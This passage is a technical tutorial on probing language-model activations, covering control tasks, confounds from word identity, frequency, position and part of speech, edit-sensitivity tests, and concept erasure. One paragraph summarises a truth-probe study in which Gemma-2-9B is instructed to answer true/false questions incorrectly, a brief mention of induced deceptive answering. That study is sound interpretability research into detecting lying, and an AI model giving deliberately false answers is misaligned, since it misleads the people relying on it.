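The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on real tags may well come from memorization. Shrinking the network to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during fitting, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it didn't help. At a typical setting, the network's selectivity was 4.1. Fitting on fewer sentences did help, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words.

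Accuracy is a poor basis for selectivity when a yes-or-no category is rare, because a probe that always answers "no" is highly accurate on both the real and the control labels. Subtracting the control-label AUROC from the real-label AUROC avoids this problem.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. A control task gives "love" a single label, even though it can be a noun or a verb, and the best possible model for the task simply memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words. The objection applies less to a category defined by a word list, because the real labels also give each word a single label. It applies fully if annotators label each use in context, so that "bitter" is sometimes labelled as an emotion and sometimes as a taste.

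### Why control accuracy depends on the activations

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard safeguard and treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This assumes that control accuracy measures only the probe's capacity to memorise. If that were true, the probe should do equally well on the control task whatever activations it receives.

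*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Two of its three probes were ordinary classifiers on activations. The third was a learned prefix, a series of vectors placed before the sentence to make GPT-2 output the tag itself.

| Probe | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
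|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 74.5% | 7.7% | 19.8 |
| Two-layer network | 69.6% | 45.7% | 24.4 |
| Logistic regression | 48.8% | 35.8% | 40.8 |

Control accuracy fell for all three probes when the weights were random, so it depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Selectivity and accuracy on the random model also give different rankings of the probes. The learned prefix has the worst selectivity of the three, but it learned almost nothing about the real tags from the random model. It scored 13.1%, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag, 38.8% for logistic regression and 47.9% for the network.

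Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe memorises easily or that word identity is easy to read from the activations. When two probes use the same activations, the difference in their control accuracies does reflect the probes. (That isn't quite true of the classifiers in the table, because logistic regression used only GPT-2's last layer and the network used a mixture of layers.)

Comparing layers is harder. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher because word identity is easier to read there. That explanation is plausible, but it concerns word identity, and the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't establish that it represents grammar better.

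*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the subtraction with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that stores a long list of words needs more bits than one that uses a simple rule. The paper argues that, with this measure, probes don't need to be tuned for selectivity.

### The random-label control on SAE latents

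Bondielli and colleagues ran a control task on their SAE latents from Llama-3-8B, in which they assigned each word type a random tag. The probe had an accuracy of 0.54 on the random tags, compared with 0.88 on the real ones. They call the word-identity confound "not negligible" but conclude from the 34-point gap that it plays only a minor role.

The gap rules out a probe that only memorizes a separate label for each word, since such a probe would do about as well on random tags as on real ones. But real tags can be easier to learn than random ones even without context. Words with the same tag often have similar input embeddings, so a probe can learn that a region of the space contains adverbs instead of learning "quickly" and "slowly" separately. The probe on input embeddings also reached 0.88. The gap is therefore good evidence that the real tags follow similarities between words, but those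 similarities may already be present in the vocabulary.

A probe can only memorise in the control task, but with real tags it may need to memorise only the exceptions. The figure of 0.54 therefore isn't the share of the real result that comes from memorising, either.

### Splitting by word type

A more direct approach is to test the probe on words it has never seen. The researcher puts all occurrences of each word type in either the fitting set or the test set. A probe can't predict random labels for new words, so it would score at chance on a control task with this split.

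Splitting by both document and word type leaves a lot of data unused. If 80% of the documents and 80% of the word types are for fitting, the probe is fitted on about 64% of the tokens and tested on about 4%. The other 32% can't be used for either, because they share a document or a word type with the fitting data but not both. Rotating through five groups of documents and five groups of word types gives 25 fits and tests every token exactly once. Averaging the AUROCs from each fit is better than pooling the scores, because scores from different probes aren't on a common scale. With only 100 emotion-verb tokens, each test would have about four, so fewer and larger groups work better for small classes.

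Variants of the same word belong on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. In *Learning to Read Out*, a study of output vectors, 37% of the positive test items had a variant in the fitting data, such as "Dog" for "dog". Keeping variants together lowered the median balanced accuracy over the study's 35 categories from 0.874 to 0.841. Most categories could still be predicted, but one, nouns for relations, fell to exactly 0.500. Its 24 vocabulary entries came from only 14 words, and its earlier success had come entirely from variants that appeared in both the fitting and test data.

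That grouping merged only tokens that differed in capitals or spaces. For emotion words, it makes sense to keep "happy", "happier" and "happiness" together as well.

A split by word type also shows how few words a result may depend on. If 60 emotion adjectives are divided into five groups, each test has 12 words, and if three of them are very common, the AUROC mostly reflects those three. Calculating an AUROC for each emotion word and averaging these with equal weights helps. To estimate uncertainty, the researcher can resample word types as well as documents.

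### What the input embeddings already separate

A probe that ranks new emotion words above other new words has learned something that emotion words share, but what it learned does not necessarily depend on the surrounding sentence. Embeddings tend to place words with similar meanings close together, so a probe fitted on "angry" may rank "furious" highly without using any context.

To check how much of the result depends on word identity alone, the researcher fits the same probe to the input embeddings (layer 0), with the same tokens and split. Any classes the probe can separate there can be separated without context. (In some models, including GPT-2, the input also contains a position vector, so the probe may be able to read position at layer 0 as well.) If emotion adjectives have an AUROC of 0.90 against other adjectives at layer 0 and 0.91 at layer 20, the result mostly reflects vocabulary.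 It would still show that the model's embeddings group emotion words together, but it would be weak evidence that the model recognises emotion in a sentence.

When labels come from a word list, a one-token word's token already determines its label, so later layers can't add information about it. A higher score in a later layer means only that a linear probe can read the information more easily there. If the label instead depends on how the word is used, the AUROC among occurrences of "bitter" is exactly 0.5 at layer 0, because they all have the same embedding, and a higher value in a later layer must come from context.

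### Words that occur in two classes

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared occurrences of the same word in two grammatical classes. From six English Universal Dependencies treebanks with 706,323 words, it took the 78 word forms, such as "walk", that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. It also took 49 nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. The six models studied had between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

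They used word forms instead of lemmas (dictionary entries that group "walk" with "walking") because different forms of a lemma are different tokens. If the noun uses were mostly "walk" and the verb uses mostly "walking", the input embeddings could separate the classes before the model used any context.

For each word i in each class c, they averaged the activations over all occurrences and split the average into four parts:

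average(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what "walk" has in both classes, and β(c) is what verbs have in common. The interaction γ(i, c) is what remains, which includes noise as well as anything specific to "walk" as a verb. To remove the noise, Houghton and colleagues split the occurrences into two halves, estimated each term in both halves, and took the dot product of the two estimates. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so on average it contributes nothing to the product.

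The table gives each part's share of the differences among these averages at the last layer, as a range over the six models.

| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the two ranges for class the other way round, but its appendix tables support the order here.)

Word identity is by far the largest part, and it is almost independent of the noun–verb direction. Removing that direction from the activations would leave more than 99% of the word effect in place. Controlling for part of speech, whether by matching or by removing a direction, therefore does almost nothing to control for word identity.

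The interaction was under 1% at layer 0, as expected when both uses of a word start from the same embedding, and it grew with depth. To find out what it contains, Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then fitted a separate probe for each word. In the largest model of each family, these probes still distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with average accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94, and its subject uses from its object uses with average accuracies of 0.80 and 0.84. When the labels were shuffled within each word, accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.52.

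Each word has its own typical contexts, and the interaction may reflect those. Houghton and colleagues estimated that one could predict between 8% and 21% of the interaction at the last layer from the activation at the preceding word. The estimate covers only what carries over in the same way for every word, but a nonlinear version changed it by at most 0.03.

For the few dozen English words and fairly small models in the study, the representation of "love" as a verb differs from the sum of a component for the word and a component for verbs. If "love" is mostly a verb in the positive set and mostly a noun in the reference set, correcting for the word and the part of speech separately will still leave a difference.

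### Frequency, length and matched random words

Emotion words may also be more common or shorter than other words of the same part of speech, and a probe can use either difference on words outside its training set. *Learning to Read Out* has a control for this that carries over well to tokens. For each real category, it builds a fake one by replacing every member with a random vocabulary entry from the same bin. The bins are defined by frequency, number of characters, vector norm, whether the entry begins with a space, and token class, such as lowercase letters, digits or punctuation. If a bin is empty, the paper loosens the match. It then fits the same probe to the fake category and repeats this 20 times. A second control keeps the real entries but shuffles their labels within bins.

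Fake categories have the same surface attributes as the real one, but their members share no meaning, so their scores measure how well a probe can do using those attributes alone. In Pythia-160M, all 35 real categories scored above the 95th percentile of both controls after 1,000 training steps, which is less than 1% of the model's training.

With 20 repetitions, the lowest possible p-value for any one category is 1/21, or 0.048, which occurs when the real category beats all 20 fakes. Correcting for 35 categories would require a p-value of at most 0.05/35, which takes at least 699 repetitions. A study of three parts of speech would need at least 59. The paper treats the control as a check for confounds, and the agreement across 35 categories is more convincing than any individual p-value.

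For tokens, each fake category should be a set of word types, with every occurrence of those words labelled as a positive example. The researcher builds the set by replacing each emotion adjective with a random adjective of similar frequency and length, then fits the probe. A probe can memorise the fake set about as easily as the real one, because the two have the same number of words and about as many tokens. This amounts to a control task that also holds frequency constant. If the real set has an AUROC of 0.85 on new documents and the fake sets average 0.78, only the remaining 0.07 reflects what emotion words have in common. Frequencies should come from a large outside corpus, because counts of rare words in 100,000 tokens are mostly noise.

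### Position

Bondielli and colleagues found a position effect in simple test sentences such as "I saw the cute cat". Some latents that appeared to respond to pronouns were active on "I", which was always the first word. When "1." was added in front of the sentence, these latents became active on "1" instead of "I", so they had been responding to the first token, whatever it was. The paper shows one example and reports that every case tested behaved the same way.

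The first token can also distort the difference of means. Suppose the 99,000 reference tokens come from 500 documents, so about 0.5% of them come first in their document, and no emotion word comes first. If activations at the first token were 100 times as long as usual, they would add to the reference mean a component half as long as a typical activation, and that component would end up in w. The simplest solution is to leave out the first token of every text. For a similar reason, Houghton and colleagues divided each entry of the activation by its standard deviation, because a few entries with very large values would otherwise have dominated their measurements.

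Token positions can also differ, since words such as "happy" often come near the end of a clause. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to this problem. Its probes predict whether patching an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run recovers the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.

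One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, as a control task does for a word type. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Position then predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, but nothing else does. Selectivity against this second control, measured as a difference in AUROC, was positive for all 50 main probes and averaged 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For emotion words, one could shuffle the labels among tokens with the same part of speech and a similar position.

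### Surface baselines and regression

A surface baseline extends the part-of-speech baseline described earlier to all these attributes. It is a classifier trained on each token's part of speech, log frequency, length, capitalisation and position, but no activations. A method that can pick out a middle range of frequencies, such as decision trees, is a better choice than a linear classifier, because emotion words may be neither especially common nor especially rare. In *Learning to Read Out*, a surface baseline predicted some categories well early in training, and the probes' median accuracy stayed above it only from step 512.

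An untrained copy of the model is a useful second baseline because its activations combine words and positions without any learned knowledge. *Learning to Read Out* also fitted a probe to tell which of two people in a short story was about to receive an object. The probe was 92.8% accurate on Pythia-6.9B with its initial random weights.

If the baselines do well, the next step is to match on the attributes responsible, but exact matching soon leaves too few tokens in each combination of attributes. Five bands of frequency, three of length and four of position make 60 combinations for each part of speech. The 100 emotion verbs would average fewer than two per combination, and some combinations would have no reference verbs.

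Regression can adjust for several attributes at once without bins. The researcher scores the test tokens with the probe and then fits

score = c + β·T + (a constant for each part of speech) + γ₁·log frequency + γ₂·length + γ₃·position

where T is 1 for emotion words and 0 for reference tokens. The coefficient β estimates how much higher an emotion word scores than a reference token with the same values of everything else. Suppose emotion adjectives score 0.2 higher than other adjectives and are typically three times as common, and that a tenfold increase in frequency raises the score by 0.25. Frequency then accounts for 0.25 × log₁₀ 3, or about 0.12 of the gap, leaving 0.08.

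This estimate depends on the shape of the formula. If no reference adjective is as common as "happy", the regression extrapolates beyond the data, so it's safer to drop tokens outside the frequency range that the two sets share. The formula also assumes that frequency has the same effect in every part of speech, unless a researcher adds products of frequency and part of speech. Word identity can't be one of the attributes when the labels come from a word list, because it determines T.

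The researcher can also reuse the surface baseline by weighting each reference token by p / (1 − p), where p is the baseline's probability that the token is an emotion word. When these probabilities are accurate, the weighted reference tokens have the same mix of all the attributes as the emotion words, and the researcher can calculate a weighted AUROC instead of a difference in average scores. The effective number of reference tokens is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each token's weight. If 6,930 reference adjectives have an effective number of 40, a handful of them have nearly all the weight, and the researcher needs more text with ordinary adjectives that resemble the emotion words.

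## Testing whether a probe's score still follows a confound

Matching, weighting and regression change which tokens a researcher compares. A researcher can also test directly whether a finished probe's score changes with a confound. Klein's scores T and T + αN rank tokens equally well when α is below 1, but only T + αN changes when the confound N changes and the target T does not. The test has to detect this difference.

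### Three measures of dependence

Klein uses three measures, each of which needs labels for the confound as well as the target.

Dependence with the target fixed measures how well the score predicts the confound N within each class. The researcher computes the AUROC for N separately among the positives and the negatives, then averages the two distances from 0.5. The result ranges from 0 to 0.5.

The disagreement cells are the positives without the confound and the negatives with it. The AUROC for T on these cells alone measures how well the probe's score separates positives from negatives when the confound predicts the wrong label.

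Edit sensitivity is the average change in score when an edit to the text changes only the confound N, divided by the average gap in score between positives and negatives in data where N and the target T are uncorrelated. A value of 0.5 means that changing the confound moves the score half as far as changing the target would. It is positive if the score moves in the direction that the correlation between T and N in the fitting data would predict.

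The table applies these measures to four noiseless scores, for test data in which N matches T in 90% of cases.

| Score | Ordinary AUROC | Dependence with target fixed | AUROC on disagreement cells | Edit sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T + 2N | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| −N | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | undefined |

The score T + 2N is nearly perfect on ordinary test data but ranks every pair wrongly on the disagreement cells. Those cells don't reveal the confound in T + 0.5N, because the target still outweighs it, and −N gets a perfect result on them although it doesn't include T. Klein therefore treats them as a stress test. Measuring dependence on the confound with the target fixed detects every confounded score here, but the result would also be 0.5 for T + 0.01N, because a ranking doesn't reflect the size of a difference. Only edit sensitivity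 measures that size, and it requires suitable edits.

### Klein's experiments

Klein tested four combinations of target and confound. Two language models judged every edit, and the last column gives the share that both accepted.

| Texts | Target | Confound | Edits | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
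| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation ("not", "never") | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person ("I", "my") | 1,083 | 68% |

The probes use activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over all tokens in a text. At each of seven layers, Klein fitted difference-of-means probes, logistic regression with several penalties, and partial least squares, which builds a probe from a few directions that vary with the label. In the fitting data, N matched T in 50%, 70% or 90% of texts, where 50% means no correlation. The 90% level is realistic for the biographies, in which 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women.

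People wrote the restaurant edits, and the language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the others. The judges didn't know which text was edited or what was supposed to have changed. On restaurant reviews, where human labels exist, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% of all judged edits. However, the filter also rejected half of the correct edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much any small rewording moves a score. The median shift was between 0.01 and 0.06.

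The next table gives the range of edit sensitivities among probes fitted at 90% correlation whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Confound | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best, with an AUROC of about 0.998, so AUROC gave almost no basis for choosing among them. Probes with a higher AUROC were also not reliably less sensitive to the confound. The rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models.

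The correlation in the fitting data mattered more than any natural link between target and confound. Negation occurs in 64% of negative Amazon reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet at 90% correlation, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The way a researcher samples the data can therefore turn a harmless attribute into a confound.

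When the fitting data had no correlation, the average shift mostly disappeared. It was within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate probes in three of the four settings. The exception was restaurant reviews, where sensitivity on Qwen ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Even these averages hide movement in both directions: the median average shift was 0.07, but the median absolute shift was 0.25. (Placebo edits moved the same scores by 0.06, though they were smaller than the human rewrites.)

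Klein attributes part of this to geometry. The directions for opinions of service and of food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe for one also partly measures the other, however the data are balanced. The same could happen with emotion words. In the earlier algebra, matching on part of speech left w equal to the emotion vector e. An adjective's score still includes e·a, where a is the adjective vector. This term is zero only if e and a are at right angles.

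### Choosing a probe by the disagreement cells

Researchers usually pick the layer and penalty with the best validation AUROC. Klein compared this with picking those with the best AUROC on the disagreement cells of the validation data, which requires labels for the confound but no edits. The table shows the chosen probe's edit sensitivity on Qwen at 90% correlation. In the last column, the candidates also include probes fitted after erasing the confound, as explained below.

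| Confound | Best ordinary AUROC | Best on disagreement cells | Best on disagreement cells, with erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Using the disagreement cells lowered average ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012. The benefit is worth the loss, but editing the food opinion still moved the chosen "service" score by a third to a half of the gap between the scores for good and bad service.

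The study has limits for token-level work. Its main results average activations over whole texts, although a check on Qwen that used only the last token gave a similar pattern. It covers two models and one confound at a time, and none of the confounds was part of speech. Some accepted edits were also faulty. Two other language models each judged that between 12% and 22% of a sample of negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or broken the text. However, *Probing the Probes* (2025) supports the main finding. It reports that linear classifiers fitted on equal numbers of positive and negative examples often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept.

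### The disagreement test for emotion words

This example applies Klein's method to the invented corpus and is not a published result. Let T mark emotion words, and let N distinguish adjectives from verbs. The disagreement cells are the 100 emotion verbs and the 6,930 ordinary adjectives. A scorer that uses only part of speech scores every ordinary adjective higher than every emotion verb, so its AUROC on these cells is 0, although it reached 0.90 on the whole corpus.

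A real probe will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each cell, that being an emotion word raises the score by d, and that being an adjective instead of a verb raises it by a. The AUROC for emotion verbs against ordinary adjectives is then

Φ((d − a) / √2)

For two words of the same part of speech, *a* cancels, and for emotion adjectives compared with ordinary verbs, it changes sign. The table uses *d* = 1.5.

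| a / d | Emotion adjectives against ordinary verbs | Same part of speech | Emotion verbs against ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

All four probes perform equally well within a part of speech, so comparing them there can't show how much their scores depend on part of speech. That dependence matters when somebody compares scores across parts of speech, for example to judge whether one text is more emotional than another. With a/d at 2, a text could get a higher average score just by having more adjectives.

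It's best to report all three AUROCs, because a probe that scores verbs above adjectives would get too high an AUROC on the disagreement cells, as −N does, but would do worse in the opposite comparison. Small groups also make the AUROCs noisy. With 100 emotion verbs and all the ordinary adjectives, the standard error near chance is about 0.03 if tokens are independent. A validation set with a fifth of the documents would have about 20 emotion verbs and a standard error of about 0.065, which is too large to choose between similar layers. Comparing emotion nouns with ordinary adjectives would give three times as many positives.

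Part of speech is harder to edit than gender, because changing a word's part of speech usually changes the word itself. Some words can keep the same form. For example, changing "they fear the dark" to "their fear of the dark" turns "fear" from a verb into a noun and keeps the emotion. A suitable placebo edit would be "we fear the dark", where "fear" is still a verb. If grammar is arguably part of the category, as with action words, a change in score when the part of speech changes doesn't necessarily indicate a problem with the probe.

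### Erasing a confound by projection

A researcher can also try to remove the confound from the activations before fitting the probe. The simplest method takes the difference of means between tokens with and without the confound and scales it to length 1. Calling this direction v, erasure replaces each activation h with

h − (v·h)v

Deleting the part of h that lies along v gives both groups the same mean. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the group means are equal if and only if no linear classifier can predict the confound better than a constant guess. Its method, also called LEACE, equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

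It is hard to find a v that contains only the confound. In the balanced version of the invented corpus, which has 1,000 emotion words and 1,000 random reference tokens, 600 of the 670 adjectives (90%) are emotion words, compared with 400 of the 1,330 other tokens (30%). The mean adjective minus the mean of everything else therefore contains about 0.6e, and erasing it would remove much of the emotion signal. In the full corpus the figures are 8% and 0.4%, so the direction contains less than 0.08e. Erasing this direction therefore removes more of the emotion signal when the classes are balanced.

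Fitting a classifier for the confound to find v can also pick up the target's features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the confound's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. In their experiments, repeated projection removed more of the target as its correlation with the confound grew, and eventually reduced the main classifier to chance accuracy.

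For the erased probes, Klein avoids the most obvious form of this mixing by computing the difference within each class. Subtracting emotion verbs from emotion adjectives, and ordinary verbs from ordinary adjectives, cancels the vector e in both cases. Klein then projects out both directions and fits logistic regression.

On Qwen with 90% correlation, erasure lowered the edit sensitivity of a logistic regression probe from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender, 0.17 to 0.07 for the first person, and 0.83 to 0.34 for opinions of food. AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in each case.

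Some sensitivity remains, probably because erasure equalises averages in one sample. A sample of 2,000 texts with 90% correlation has only about 100 texts in each cell where the label and the confound disagree, so the estimated directions are noisy. Individual edits may also move an activation in ways the average difference doesn't capture. For example, changing "the soup was cold" need not have the same effect as changing "the soup was bland". Klein didn't test these explanations.

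*LEACE* illustrates another limit. A classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies, and its success rate differed between men and women in the same profession. Erasing gender cut the typical difference from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. This is probably because erasure makes the average representation the same for men and women overall, but not necessarily within each profession.

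### What happens when a model loses part of speech

Erasure can also test whether a model uses a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased properties from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. To erase part of speech, the paper fitted a linear classifier for it, projected out the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag. For 12 broad tags, this removed 264 directions from the 768-dimensional activations.

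Removing that many directions might lower accuracy regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they restored the part-of-speech labels and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing part-of-speech information could explain the drop.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with methods that remove one direction per tag. With the word to predict visible in the input, BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure.

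| Erasure method | Directions removed | Accuracy without part of speech | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, original study | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Repeated projection, replication | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Differences of means | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Removing part of speech hurt more than removing random directions with every method, so BERT does seem to use it. The loss was 32 points in the original study, but much of that was probably damage to other information, and the more precise methods gave a loss of 4 to 7 points. With 45 finer tags, repeated projection in the replication hurt less than removing random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses them. The difference-of-means method still showed a clear effect, with 65.4% accuracy compared with 93.9% after removing random directions.

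The effect also varied by part of speech. When BERT predicted masked words, the original erasure lowered accuracy by 74 points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners, but by 12 for verbs and adjectives and 9 for nouns. The erasure had the least effect on the open classes, which contain nearly all emotion words.

Larger models also seem to rely on part of speech. *LEACE* reports that erasing it at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. As in all these experiments, part of the increase may come from losing information that only correlates with the tags.

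Later layers can also recover information erased at an earlier one. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, part-of-speech probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. To keep part of speech out of an emotion probe, a researcher therefore has to erase it at the layer the probe uses.

### What a score tracks and what a model uses

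Klein edits the text and measures the probe's score, whereas amnesic probing changes the activations and measures the model's output, so the result of one test doesn't determine the result of the other. BERT's use of part of speech to predict words doesn't establish that part of speech confounds a particular emotion probe. A probe that passes every test for confounds may still detect something the model never uses.

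Elazar and colleagues found that a probe can read information a model doesn't use. Their probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but erasing this property left the model's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

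In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared on both lists. Removing 16 latents that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. However, removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones.

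This result follows partly from ranking latents by response, which selects latents that should affect the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The order stayed the same, but the claim that probe-only latents hardly matter looks weaker.

For emotion words, the corresponding test removes the probe's direction from the activations and measures how much the model's predictions change. Removing random directions is too weak a control, because a probe fitted on unmatched tokens has a large grammatical component, and removing its direction could harm the predictions through grammar alone. A stronger control is to also remove a part-of-speech direction by itself and compare the two effects.
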